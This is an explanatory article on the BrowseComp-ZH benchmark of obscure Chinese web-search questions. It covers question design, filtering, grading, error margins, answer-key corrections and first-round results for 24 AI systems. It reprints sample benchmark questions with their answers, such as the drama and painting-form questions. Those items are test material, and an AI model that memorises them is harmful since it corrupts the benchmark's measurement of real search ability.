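# BrowseComp-ZH: a test of finding obscure facts on the Chinese web

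## What BrowseComp-ZH tests and how its scores are read

BrowseComp-ZH is a set of 289 questions in Chinese that tests whether an AI system can find an obscure fact on the web. Each question describes something without naming it and has one short answer. Sixteen authors from universities and companies including Peking University and Alibaba created the set (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *BrowseComp-ZH*, appeared on 27 April 2025. The best system tested in the paper, OpenAI's Deep Research, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. AI developers have since used the set to compare their own systems.

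One question asks for the title of a well-known television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993. The first female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou, in Zhejiang province, and the male lead appeared "six years later" on the Spring Festival Gala, state television's New Year variety show. The answer is 父母爱情, which MyDramaList lists in English as *Romance of Our Parents (2014)*.

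### How a browsing agent works on such a question

A single search works poorly here because each condition concerns a different person, and a page about one may not mention the others. A browsing agent addresses this by searching more than once. It is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that runs searches, opens pages and chooses what to look up next before it answers.

On the drama question, an agent might search for actresses whose husbands come from Huzhou, pick one, and check each drama in her credits against the other conditions. To check *Romance of Our Parents*, it would need to find the cast and then search for each actor. The cast list in Mewayz's *Romance of Our Parents (2014)* begins with Guo Tao, Mei Ting and Liu Lin. The last condition is also open to interpretation because the question doesn't state when the six years start. They could start with the first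 broadcast in February 2014, which would point to the 2020 gala, or in 1993, which would point to 1999.

Most agents do this with two tools, one for searching and one for visiting pages. In *WebSailor* (2025), each search query returns ten results with titles, snippets and web addresses, and each page visit returns a summary focused on what the model said it was looking for. The model reasons in writing about what came back and picks its next action, repeating this until it gives a final answer.

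*ReSum* (2025) prints part of a run on a question about a Chinese film. By the seventh round, the agent had noted that the 1956 film *Shangganling* came from a script with a different title, "Twenty-Four Days", that Sha Meng, one of its directors, had taught at the same school as the actress Ouyang Ruqiu, and that she was born in Anhui province. Each of these facts matched one clue, and the question specifically required the birthplace.

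At each step, the model receives the question and everything it has written, searched for and read so far. This input grows until it reaches the model's maximum length. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, stopped each run after 128 turns or 150 minutes and counted a run without an answer as a failure. Tongyi DeepResearch, one of their six agents, gave no answer in 38% of its runs, mostly because its input reached the maximum length.

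On a related English set with a fixed collection of documents, six agents made a median of between 14 and 33 searches per question. The agent with the lowest median was the most accurate and the one with the highest was the least accurate, so searching more does not necessarily produce better answers. Deep research systems are browsing agents built for many rounds of search, often lasting minutes or longer.

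### BrowseComp and the case for new Chinese questions

BrowseComp-ZH follows BrowseComp, an English set that OpenAI published in the same month. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, according to EvalScope's *BrowseComp* page, and their short answers are hard to find but easy to check. Human trainers wrote them, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), and OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research could not solve them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a trial in which human annotators solved 30% of the questions when they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

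Zhou and colleagues give several reasons for writing new questions instead of translating those 1,266, although translation would have taken much less work. A translated question often reads unnaturally and makes a poor search query. The sites that English questions rely on, such as Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, have either no Chinese equivalent or one with a very different structure. Translation can also make a hard question easy, because the translated words happen to match the keywords on the right page. They add that Chinese information is spread across many platforms under inconsistent names, and that search engines index it unreliably.

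These reasons are plausible, but the paper does not test translated questions alongside native ones, so it does not measure how much difference native writing makes. Later projects have taken different approaches. For *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) had fluent speakers write 423 questions directly in 13 languages. They contrast this with XBCP, a set that keeps its questions in English and translates the documents that contain the answers.

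### What is in the set

The 289 questions cover eleven subject areas, unevenly. The percentages below come from Zhou and colleagues, and the counts follow from them.

| Subject | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television | 15.6% | 45 |
| Art | 13.8% | 40 |
| Geography | 12.8% | 37 |
| Music | 11.1% | 32 |
| History | 10.0% | 29 |
| Medicine | 9.0% | 26 |
| Policy and law | 3.5% | 10 |
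| Academic papers | 2.4% | 7 |
| Technology, sports and video games together | 21.8% | 63 |

Film, art and geography make up about two fifths of the set, so an overall score depends more on finding actors and paintings than on finding statutes. Scores for the small subjects are almost uninformative. Only seven questions cover academic papers, so one more correct answer raises the score on that subject by 14 points.

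Most questions are 60 to 90 Chinese characters long, and most answers are 5 to 10. The drama question has about 70 characters, or about 50 words in the published English translation. The agent has to find the one drama that meets all three conditions, which it can check in any order.

In other questions, each step depends on the one before. *BrowseConf* (2025) reproduces one that starts from a famous poet whose examination papers impressed two examiners, one of whom had a surname that is also the name of a flower. The poet's birthplace borders a second city to the south. That city produced a male star who became famous through a 2022 television drama, and the question is when his university was founded. Misidentifying the poet makes every later step unreliable. In the printed run, the agent assumed in its opening notes that the surname was Hua, the general word for "flower", although Mei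 (plum blossom) or Lan (orchid) would fit the clue at least as well.

Zhou and colleagues publish the questions and answers in their repository as an encrypted file, with a script to decrypt it, to keep them out of the text that developers collect for training. This guards against accidental training on the questions, but anyone who wants to train a model on them can still decrypt the file.

### Grading

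In the first test, Zhou and colleagues asked every system for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They also instructed models without search tools to answer from their own knowledge and not tell the user to look the answer up. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the answers with the reference answers recorded by the question writers. Its grading instructions, taken from BrowseComp, were to extract the final answer and judge only whether it matched, with a small tolerance for numbers, and not to try to solve the problem itself.

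Commercial search products tend not to follow formatting instructions, so human annotators graded their answers. The annotators entered the questions through each product's ordinary interface, found the answer in each reply and compared it with the reference answer.

Later users of BrowseComp-ZH have often replaced GPT-4o with another judge, which probably matters little. When Aji and colleagues regraded their own questions with different judge models, overall scores changed by at most 0.80 points. Their questions, like those in BrowseComp-ZH, have short, unambiguous answers, so a similar figure is likely for BrowseComp-ZH, where 0.80 points is about two questions.

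A bigger limitation is that only the final answer counts. A lucky guess scores as well as a careful search, and the score doesn't show why a wrong answer was wrong. Liu and Zhu examined the failures behind such scores on their English set. For five of the six agents, in between 51.6% and 64.1% of failures the agent never retrieved a document sufficient to give the answer. In the rest, the agent retrieved one and still failed. Better searching would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

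### One attempt or four

Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly. When a system gets one attempt at each question, papers sometimes report its accuracy as "pass@1", as *K-BrowseComp* (2026) does for a Korean counterpart of BrowseComp-ZH.

An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because models choose their words partly at random and a different first query can lead to different pages. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore gives each system four independent attempts at each question in BrowseComp-ZH and other sets. It reports avg@4, the share of all attempts that are correct, and pass@4, the share of questions the system answers correctly at least once.

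A system's avg@4 and pass@4 can differ widely. If it answers four of ten questions correctly on every attempt, another four on only one of four attempts, and the last two never, its avg@4 is 50% and its pass@4 is 80%. Avg@4 is comparable to an ordinary accuracy score because it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@4 measures the share of questions the system answers correctly at least once in four attempts, but a user with four different answers and no answer key would not know which to believe.

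Scores also depend on the tools, search engine, step limit and instructions the model is given. *K-BrowseComp* allows 10 searches per question, while *LiveBrowseComp* allows 250 steps. Some developers also test on only part of the question set. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports a BrowseComp-ZH score from 200 randomly chosen questions, to save on search costs.

### The margin of error

Even with an identical set-up, 289 questions is a small sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger supply of similar questions, and works out how far the score could have moved with a different draw. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

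√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Deep Research's 42.9% is 124 correct answers out of 289. The standard error is √(0.429 × 0.571 / 289), or 2.9 percentage points, which makes the margin about 5.7 points either way. The score is compatible with an underlying ability anywhere from about 37% to 49%. The margin narrows towards the ends of the scale, to about 3.5 points for a score of 10% and 4.1 for a score of 85%. On a 200-question sample, a score of 42.9% would have a margin of 6.9 points.

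Repeating the test averages out the luck in a system's answers, but not the luck in which questions the test includes. Miller works through a case where question difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the system always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. In that case, four attempts per question halve the variance of the score, and even unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of it. With 289 questions, the margin of error would be 5.8 points for one attempt, 4.1 for four and 3.3 for unlimited attempts.

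All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Ten people wrote the candidate questions for BrowseComp-ZH, and if one writer's questions tend to be hard for the same reason, the score is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent questions. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. The effect here is probably much weaker, but it would widen the 5.7-point margin.

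A comparison between two systems is less certain than either score alone because both scores can be off. For two systems near 43%, the margin on the gap between them is about 8 points if only the two percentages are known. Results for each question can narrow that margin, since systems tend to fail on the same questions and the error they share cancels out. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 5.7 points. Either way, a lead of two or three points (six to nine questions) is too small to rely on. *evalci* (2026) makes the same point about language model tests in general, noting that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

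## How the questions were written, filtered and later checked

Ten annotators wrote 480 draft questions for Zhou and colleagues. All ten had a master's or doctoral degree and long experience with both language models and web search. They then threw out questions that a person could answer quickly or that had more than one valid answer, which left the final 289.

| Step | Questions removed | Share removed | Questions left |
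|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators write drafts | – | – | 480 |
| Another annotator finds the answer within ten minutes | 76 | 15.8% | 404 |
| Annotators confirm a second valid answer | 115 | 28.5% | 289 |

### Starting from the answer

The annotators used reverse design, which means they picked an answer first and then wrote a question that points to it without naming it. Each annotator chose at least five of the eleven subject areas based on personal interest. For each subject they collected several facts, such as a person's name, a date, a title or an institution. A fact qualified if it was not common knowledge and anyone could confirm it from reliable sources without interpretation or inference. Zhou and colleagues suspect that law and academic papers have so few questions because such facts are harder to source in those areas.

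The annotator then described the answer through conditions it has to meet, called constraints. A constraint can concern a time, a place, a category or some descriptive detail, and most questions combine at least two of these kinds.

This produces hard questions because facts are often much easier to look up in one direction than in the other. Someone who starts from *Romance of Our Parents* can find its lead actress, her husband and his home town, Huzhou, in a few page visits. Working backwards from Huzhou requires finding out which actresses married men from there, and there may be no page that lists them.

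Each annotator then searched for the answer using three different keyword combinations on each of Baidu, Bing's Chinese site and Google, nine searches in all. If the answer appeared on the first page of results from any engine, they rewrote the question or added a constraint. This check was limited because the engines cover the Chinese web unevenly and the annotators chose the keywords for their own questions.

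They also recorded at least one authoritative web address that connects the constraints to the answer. One address is little documentation for a question like the drama one, whose conditions concern three different people. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question for 830 of the English BrowseComp questions. Anyone checking a question without the full set of pages has to redo much of the question writer's research.

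In the last test at the drafting stage, the annotators gave each question to GPT-4o and DeepSeek, both with web search switched on. If both systems consistently found the right answer with little effort, the annotators made the question harder by making a constraint implicit or replacing telltale keywords with vaguer ones. A question that only one system could answer was allowed to stay.

Replacing the name of a province with "a provincial heritage list" makes a question harder to search for, but more things then fit the description. Each such revision makes it more likely that another answer meets all the constraints, which may be part of the reason annotators later rejected more than a quarter of the remaining questions for having more than one valid answer.

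### The painting question

One of the two sample questions in the paper asks for a form of traditional Chinese painting. The answer is 锦灰堆 (*jin hui dui*), which Zhou and colleagues translate as "Heaps of Brocade and Ash". The question gives four groups of clues:

- **Period.** The form originated in the Yuan dynasty (1271–1368) and became popular late in the Qing, which fell in 1912. This excludes older forms, twentieth-century ones and any that had gone out of fashion by the nineteenth century. As search terms, though, the names of two dynasties match an enormous number of pages about Chinese art.
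- **Legend.** A famous painter supposedly invented it on a whim after drinking. This excludes forms that have no named inventor. The painter's name would be the best possible keyword, and the question leaves it out. Chinese art history also has plenty of stories about painters and calligraphers who worked drunk.
- **Heritage listing.** A province added the form to its list of intangible cultural heritage between 2010 and 2015. This excludes forms that no province listed in those years. The question doesn't say which province, and mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments. Their lists also cover much more than painting, and someone scanning one could easily pass over an entry called "Heaps of Brocade and Ash".
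- **Skills.** The artist has to master many painting techniques and write many styles of script. This excludes forms that rely on a single technique, and it suggests pictures with writing in them. The words themselves are so general that they could describe a large share of classical painters.

None of the three characters in the answer appears in the question. The question also omits what the paintings depict, which is probably what someone trying to identify one would search for first.

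An agent that doesn't know the form from its training might search for the drinking legend together with words for heritage listing, collect the names of a few unusual painting forms, and look up each one. Once it has the right name, checking it against the clues is quick, because a single encyclopedia entry could cover the period, the legend and the listing.

The clues are less independent than they look, because if the legendary inventor lived under the Yuan, the Yuan origin and the drinking story may both come from the same tradition. A historian who doubts the story might date the form differently, and an agent that read that historian's work could reject the right answer because it seemed to fail the first clue.

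### Ten minutes with a search engine

The annotators had tested their own questions, but Zhou and colleagues worried that differences in search skill and background knowledge had let some easy ones through. So the annotators tried each other's questions, using search engines but no language models, with a limit of ten minutes per question. They removed the 76 questions whose answers they found in time. A question stayed if the checker failed to find the answer and judged the question logical and verifiable.

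This is the paper's only information about human performance, and it concerns the drafts. Zhou and colleagues report no human accuracy for the final 289 questions. A question stayed in the set only if the person checking it failed to answer it within ten minutes, which is a short time for a question that may need half a dozen pages. In the English trial described earlier, people had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The six evaluators for *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a newer set of search questions, all had a master's degree or doctorate, and they also worked on each question until they solved it or two hours had passed. Without a similar trial on BrowseComp-ZH, nobody can say whether an agent that scores 43% or 80% on it does better than a patient person.

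The paper also does not report how many people tried each question. If only one person did, the outcome depended heavily on who it was. A doctor may need three minutes to answer a medical question that someone interested in film and music can't answer in time. If half of the annotators could have solved a question in time, a single randomly chosen checker would still have had a 50% chance of letting it through.

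### Looking for a second answer

Reverse design makes it hard to be sure that an answer is unique. The question writer can confirm that the chosen answer meets every constraint, but to show that nothing else does, they would have to check every other painting form, drama or person that might fit.

Zhou and colleagues used the five AI systems that performed best on the 404 remaining questions to suggest alternative answers: OpenAI's Deep Research (called "DeepSearch" in this part of the paper), the search product Perplexity, ByteDance's assistant Doubao with deep reasoning switched on, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system gave its reasoning and an answer, and annotators rejected a question if any answer other than the reference answer also met all the constraints. This removed 115 questions, but it was cleaner than accepting both answers, since a third might also have existed.

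The procedure can only find a second answer if one of the systems proposes it. Suppose each of the five systems independently has a 20% chance of naming a question's second answer. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the procedure would find about two thirds of the ambiguous questions. If it found 115, there would be about 171 among the 404, and about 56 would still be in the final set. If each system's chance is 40%, all five miss only 8% of the ambiguous questions, and about 10 remain.

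The paper doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. The suggestions are probably not independent, because systems trained on similar text tend to suggest the same things. The results table also lists o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as having no browsing. If they ran the same way during filtering, two of the five suggestions for each question came from memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee that each answer is unique.

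The annotators also had to decide what to do with an alternative answer when they could confirm most of the constraints but not all, and the paper doesn't describe how they did this. Such partial confirmation is common. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, split English questions into their separate requirements and had a model mark each one as supported, contradicted or not found for a given answer. They looked closely at ten wrong answers, five each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The GPT-5-mini answers had support for 43% of the requirements and the Gemini 3 Flash answers for 81%. Of the 50 requirements without support, only 6 were contradicted, and the other 44 had no clear evidence either way.

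So a wrong answer usually looks like a right one with some evidence missing. Annotators who rule out an alternative answer because evidence is missing will reject fewer questions than those who give it the benefit of the doubt. Some of the 115 rejected questions may have had a unique answer, and some of the 289 kept questions may have a second answer that an annotator dismissed because the confirming page was hard to find.

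### Systems that helped to filter and were then tested

All five systems that proposed answers for this check also took part in the first test. On each of the 115 rejected questions, at least one of the five had given a valid answer that differed from the reference answer, so the rejected questions are not a random sample.

Deep Research's score of 42.9% comes from matching 124 reference answers on the final set, after a filter that used its own answers had removed 115 of 404 questions. Its score on all 404 depends on how it answered those 115. If it matched none of their reference answers, it would have scored 30.7% (124 out of 404). If it matched all of them, and the other four systems supplied every alternative answer, it would have scored 59.2% (239 out of 404). Both extremes are unlikely, and the paper doesn't give the actual figure.

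The filter probably helps the five systems as a group. Suppose Deep Research had named a valid painting form that the question's writer hadn't thought of. The annotators would have removed the question, so the answer would not have counted as an error. But if a later system names a valid form that none of the five proposed, the question is still in the set, and the system loses a point for a correct answer. The five took five of the six highest scores in the first test, but Zhou and colleagues had chosen them because they did best on the 404 questions, so the ranking can't be used to measure this advantage.

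GPT-4o and DeepSeek were at a disadvantage, because annotators had rewritten questions that both answered easily. This may have contributed to DeepSeek's low score with search in the first test. The effect is probably smaller for GPT-4o, which had web search when the questions were drafted but not in the test.

The ten-minute check removed questions that people could answer with a few searches. Most agents would presumably have done well on those too, so scores on the final set are lower than they would have been on the 480 drafts, as the designers intended.

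### Twenty-four corrected answers

In January 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan published the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, which describes its language model of that name. The developers write that they noticed errors in the original BrowseComp-ZH annotations and "manually revised the answers for 24 cases". They don't mention rewording any questions.

They link to a public repository named BrowseComp-ZH-revised. The report doesn't list the 24 cases or explain how the developers found them, so the number is harder to interpret. A revised answer could correct a mistake, update a fact that had changed since the annotators wrote it down, or add a second name for the same thing.

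If all 24 original answers were simply wrong, an agent that found the true answer to every question would match the original key on 265 of 289, or 91.7%. An agent with 231 matches would score 80% on the original key, but it would have answered 87% of the 265 questions whose reference answers are right. If some of the 24 revisions only added an alternative spelling or a second valid answer, a perfect agent could still match the original key on some of those questions and score somewhat above 91.7%.

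A score well above 92% on the original key would be suspicious, because the agent would have to give the same wrong answers as the annotators. That could happen if both relied on the same mistaken web page, or if the answer key had leaked into the agent's training data.

The corrections also make it harder to compare systems. An agent that finds the true answer to 18 of the 24 questions would score 6.2 points higher on the revised key than on the original, which is more than the gap between many competing systems. The LongCat developers took other models' scores from the reports of the companies that made them, so their comparison may set a score on the revised key beside scores on the original.

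How the errors were found also matters, because most methods find only some of them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, explains this problem. Its checks covered questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. Errors in the answer key are concentrated there, so the search was efficient, but measuring the error rate in the whole set would have required checking a random sample. About 95 entries were also left unchanged where a capable system disagreed with the key but the key couldn't be proved wrong.

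A developer testing its own model has a list of that model's failures, so the 24 may well have come from the same kind of search. If so, 24 would be an undercount, because questions where LongCat agreed with a wrong reference answer would have been missed. The revised key would also slightly favour LongCat over a model whose failures nobody had reviewed, because correcting a failed question can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse.

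### Errors in the English set

BrowseComp has had more thorough checks than BrowseComp-ZH, and they give some idea of what goes wrong when people write questions this way.

Chen and colleagues wanted a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, so they had to find the pages that support each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 model all 1,266 questions with the answers and prompted it to find a page supporting each clue. It returned nothing usable for 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because at least one page failed to download. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that justified each clue and searched for at least 20 minutes more when the evidence was insufficient. Of the questions they checked, 830 passed.

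Most of the 175 questions that failed were rejected because the students couldn't gather enough evidence, which doesn't prove that the answers were wrong. But some questions were clearly faulty. One asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. Chen and colleagues also removed 13 questions with ambiguous or multiple answers. One asked for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum, but the story credits three usernames.

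Errors remained after this. Zhao and colleagues took a random 200 of the 830 questions and used their method to look for two warning signs. If a model gave the reference answer but the evidence did not support one of the requirements, the question might contain a false clue. If two different answers met every requirement, the question might have more than one valid answer. Two of the researchers then independently examined each flagged question and counted an error only when both agreed. They confirmed errors in ten questions, or 5% of the sample. That figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points and includes only errors that the method flagged.

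Four of the ten questions contained a clue that was false or that the researchers couldn't reconcile with the sources. One described an article about *The Little Mermaid* whose author had won an architecture medal, but the medal winner was someone else with the same name. Another called a rapper's debut album a mixtape. In a third, a man leaves school one year after entering it, but he actually left sooner. The fourth put a mosque's interior at more than 400,000 square feet, although Wikipedia's figure works out to about 250,000. It also gave the wrong period for a nearby hospital.

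The other six had more than one valid answer. In three, the answers were different names for the same person or place, such as "Peaceful Valley" and "Peaceful Valley Gardens". The remaining three had distinct answers: two books by one author, two mushroom researchers, and three of an esports player's former teams.

The two cases of mistaken identity show how reverse design can go wrong. A writer who starts from a name and searches for more facts about that person can land on a page about a namesake and turn it into a constraint. The writer never has to solve the question from the clues, so the contradiction goes unnoticed. Common Chinese names make the same mistake easy in BrowseComp-ZH. Such a question also penalises careful work, because an agent that checks every clue may reject the reference answer when one doesn't fit, while an agent that stops after three matching clues is marked correct.

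The 5% here and the 8.3% in BrowseComp-ZH (24 of 289 questions) measure different things, so they don't show that the Chinese set has more errors. Zhao and colleagues reworded the four faulty questions and accepted more answers to the six ambiguous ones. The original reference answers stayed valid, so an agent could have scored on all ten questions before the repairs. The LongCat developers changed the answers themselves. The 8.3% also comes from people who examined an unknown number of questions by an unknown method, whereas the 5% comes from a random sample of English questions that had already been through 400 hours of checking.

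The *FineVerify* method would probably be less reliable on BrowseComp-ZH than on the fixed English collection, because its checks would have to run on the live web. When the right answer was among the candidates, GPT-5-mini picked it 99.2% of the time on the fixed English collection and 89.0% of the time on DeepSearchQA, which requires live search. The questions in the two sets also differ, so live search accounts for only part of that gap.

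### How an answer key ages

A reference answer can be right when the annotator records it and wrong a year later. The drama question includes a clue about the lead actress's *current* husband. If she divorced or remarried, the clue would become false, and an agent that checked it could reasonably reject the correct drama. The painting question is much safer because its heritage clue refers to 2010 to 2015, and what the provinces did then will not change. Writers can protect a question by dating anything that might change. For example, one of the English questions, about a field whose owner studies fungi, describes the owner's household "as of December 2023".

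Pages can also disappear while the facts stay the same. The reference answer is then still right, but an agent may be unable to find it or to confirm one of the clues. No one has published how often this happens on BrowseComp-ZH. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 English questions for missing pages, 12% of those whose pages they tried to download. That figure is a poor guide because o3 had made up some of the addresses, and some pages were online but difficult for their software to download.

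Sometimes a page stays online but its contents change. Zhao and colleagues describe a question about which countries had the most mammography machines per person in 2023. When they opened the relevant page from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in April 2026, it showed figures for 2022. A reader could switch to 2023 on the page, but the web address stayed the same, so a program that only fetched that address never saw the 2023 figures. The model checking the correct answer, "Finland", reported finding no evidence.

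New pages can make a question easier. Each question passed a filter of nine searches before the set came out in April 2025. If someone has since written an article that collects the careers and marriages of the cast of *Romance of Our Parents*, a single search might now be enough. New pages can also reveal a second valid answer that nobody could have found in 2025.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of this by having every system tested on their version search the same 100,195 documents, so scores from 2025 and 2027 would be based on the same material. However, their version no longer measures how well an agent uses a real search engine. They also had to remove 42 questions that depended on distances in Google Maps, since no fixed document could replace the live service. BrowseComp-ZH still uses the live web, so an agent tested on it today searches different pages from those Deep Research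 searched in April 2025, which may explain some of the difference between their scores.

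## The first test of 24 systems, April 2025

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and nine search products on the final 289 questions. The language models had no web access. Seven of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4, have weights that anyone can download. The other eight, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, run only on their developers' servers.

The nine products came from seven companies. Testing them through their ordinary interfaces shows what a user would get but gives the tester little control. A company can add its own instructions to the user's question, decide how often the product searches, and run a different model from the one it offers to developers. Any of these, as well as web access, could explain a difference in results between a product and a model.

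The paper reports one score per system and mentions no repeat runs. The table shows the results that matter most for the paper's conclusions. Calibration error measures how far a system's stated confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better.

| System | Web search | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | 42.9% | 9% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 29.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 27.3% | 59% |
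| Doubao, Deep Search mode | Yes | 26.0% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 23.2% | 59% |
| Perplexity, Research mode | Yes | 22.6% | 53% |
| Doubao, standard mode | Yes | 18.7% | 37% |
| Grok 3 (xAI), Research mode | Yes | 12.9% | 39% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Yes | 12.2% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.7% | 72% |
| Kimi (Moonshot), Deep Think mode | Yes | 8.0% | 58% |
| DeepSeek app, Deep Think mode | Yes | 7.6% | 65% |
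| GPT-4o | No | 6.2% | 73% |
| DeepSeek app, standard mode | Yes | 4.8% | 66% |

Eleven of the 24 systems scored below 10% and six scored above 20%. Three of those six had no web access. Deep Research came first, 13.8 points ahead of o1, a lead well outside the margin of error. The order of the next five is uncertain, because o1 in second place and Perplexity in sixth are only 6.5 points apart, within the margin of error of about 7 points.

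Five of the 24 percentages, including Perplexity's 22.6% and Grok 3's 12.9%, don't correspond to any whole number of questions out of 289. Those systems probably had one or two answers missing, which is too few to affect any comparison here.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. All seven reasoning models without web access scored higher than all eight other models. The lowest of the seven, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, got 11.1%, and the highest of the eight, DeepSeek-V3, got 8.7%. The reasoning models averaged 19.5%, and the other eight averaged 6.8%.

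Reasoning can help a model connect obscure facts it already has in memory, though it can't supply a missing one, such as an actor's home town. On the drama question, a model that reasons before answering can list dramas it knows, recall each cast and check it against the clues. Without that step, it has to produce the title more or less at once.

Zhou and colleagues support the claim with the first three pairs below. The fourth comes from the same results.

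| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, 8.7% | R1, 23.2% | 14.5 points |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17.7% | 12.2 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.3% | 20.4 points |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, thinking off, 8.0% | Qwen3-235B, thinking on, 13.2% | 5.2 points |

Only the Alibaba pair compares a model with itself. Its gap is by far the smallest, at 5.2 points, barely above the 5.0-point margin of error.

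The Google pair is the weakest evidence because Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper line, and the Pro model is a generation newer. A larger model can store more facts, which would help on these questions even without reasoning.

The two Claude models are different versions too. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning or browsing, and it scored 11.8%. Their set-up differed from the original test's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, though, they suggest that about half of the 12.2-point gap comes from changes between the versions other than reasoning.

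The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 looks fairer, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. But Lu and colleagues also tested V3-0324, a March 2025 update of V3 that they class as a non-reasoning model. It scored 24.6% without browsing, slightly better than R1 had in the original test. So further training can apparently close the whole 14.5-point gap between V3 and R1 without adding a reasoning mode. The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also less sharp than the labels suggest, because every model had to write an explanation before its answer, which gave it some space for working.

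Reasoning probably does help, then, but by something closer to 5 points than to 15 or 20.

Zhou and colleagues see the same effect in Doubao, which scored 26.0% in its Deep Search mode and 18.7% in its standard mode. That gap is also barely outside the margin of error. Deep Search may search more as well as reason more, and the test can't separate the effects of the two.

### One round of searching or several

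In single-round retrieval, a product searches once and answers from the results. In multi-round retrieval, it uses the first results to decide what to search for next. Zhou and colleagues put Kimi (8.0%), Yuanbao (12.2%) and DeepSeek (7.6%) in the single-round group, and Deep Research (42.9%), Doubao (26.0%) and Perplexity (22.6%) in the multi-round group. The single-round products averaged 9.3% and the multi-round products 30.5%. The lowest multi-round score was about ten points above the highest single-round score.

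This is expected, since a product that searches only once can find candidates for the painting question but can't search again to check them.

Grok 3's Research mode is in neither group and is hard to classify. If it searches in several rounds, as its name suggests, then its score of 12.9%, less than a point above Yuanbao's, shows that several rounds don't guarantee a good score. If it searches only once, it fits the pattern. The paper doesn't explain how the authors determined the number of rounds each product used.

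The six products also run on different models. OpenAI's o1 scored 29.1% without search, more than Doubao or Perplexity scored with search, so part of Deep Research's advantage may come from the strength of OpenAI's models.

A better test is to keep the model fixed and vary how much it searches. Lu and colleagues did this with DeepDive-32B, an agent they trained from QwQ-32B, by capping the number of tool calls it could make on each question. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH rose steadily as they raised the cap, but it exceeded QwQ-32B's score without tools, about 15%, only when the cap went above 16 calls. This supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation better than their own comparison does. It also shows that an agent with a little search can do worse than a model with none, although some capped runs may have ended before the agent was ready to answer.

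An agent allowed more searches won't necessarily make them. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches and 100 page visits for each question in the English BrowseComp. On average, the model made 14 searches and opened between one and two pages per question. It often stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck.

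Pushing an agent past that point can help. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, more than doubled its tool use on the English questions when pushed to continue, and its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%. In *K-BrowseComp*, by contrast, raising the limit on Korean questions from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4.

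An agent's score also depends on what it does between searches. On BrowseComp-ZH, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5% in a simple loop of thinking, searching and reading. Liu and colleagues then added a planning step, which separates clues that can generate candidate answers from clues that can only confirm them, and a checking step, which compares each proposed answer with every clue. They also had the agent start new attempts until it used up its allowance. With the same model and limits, the score rose to 46.0%.

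A version of the system that stopped at the first answer to pass the check scored 39.1% with all its parts, 37.7% without checking, 34.6% without planning and 32.9% without either. The differences between neighbouring scores are small for a test of 289 questions, but the whole range is consistent with planning adding several points. So multi-round products probably have a real advantage over single-round ones, but the number of rounds accounts for only some of it.

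### Whether search products beat plain models

Zhou and colleagues conclude that search products did best overall, averaging 17.3%, followed by closed models at 14.4% and open models at 10.8%.

The search products lead only because of Deep Research. The other eight averaged 14.1%, slightly less than the closed models. The lead also depends on which models are compared. Half of the closed models did no reasoning, and those models all scored below 8%. The seven reasoning models, open and closed together, averaged 19.5% without searching, more than the search products averaged even with Deep Research.

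These averages say little about the value of search, because they compare different models. Later work gives several comparisons of one model with and without search on BrowseComp-ZH:

| Model | Without search | With search | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 21.5% | 30.8% | Lu and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | 10.0% | 17.9% | *WebSailor* |
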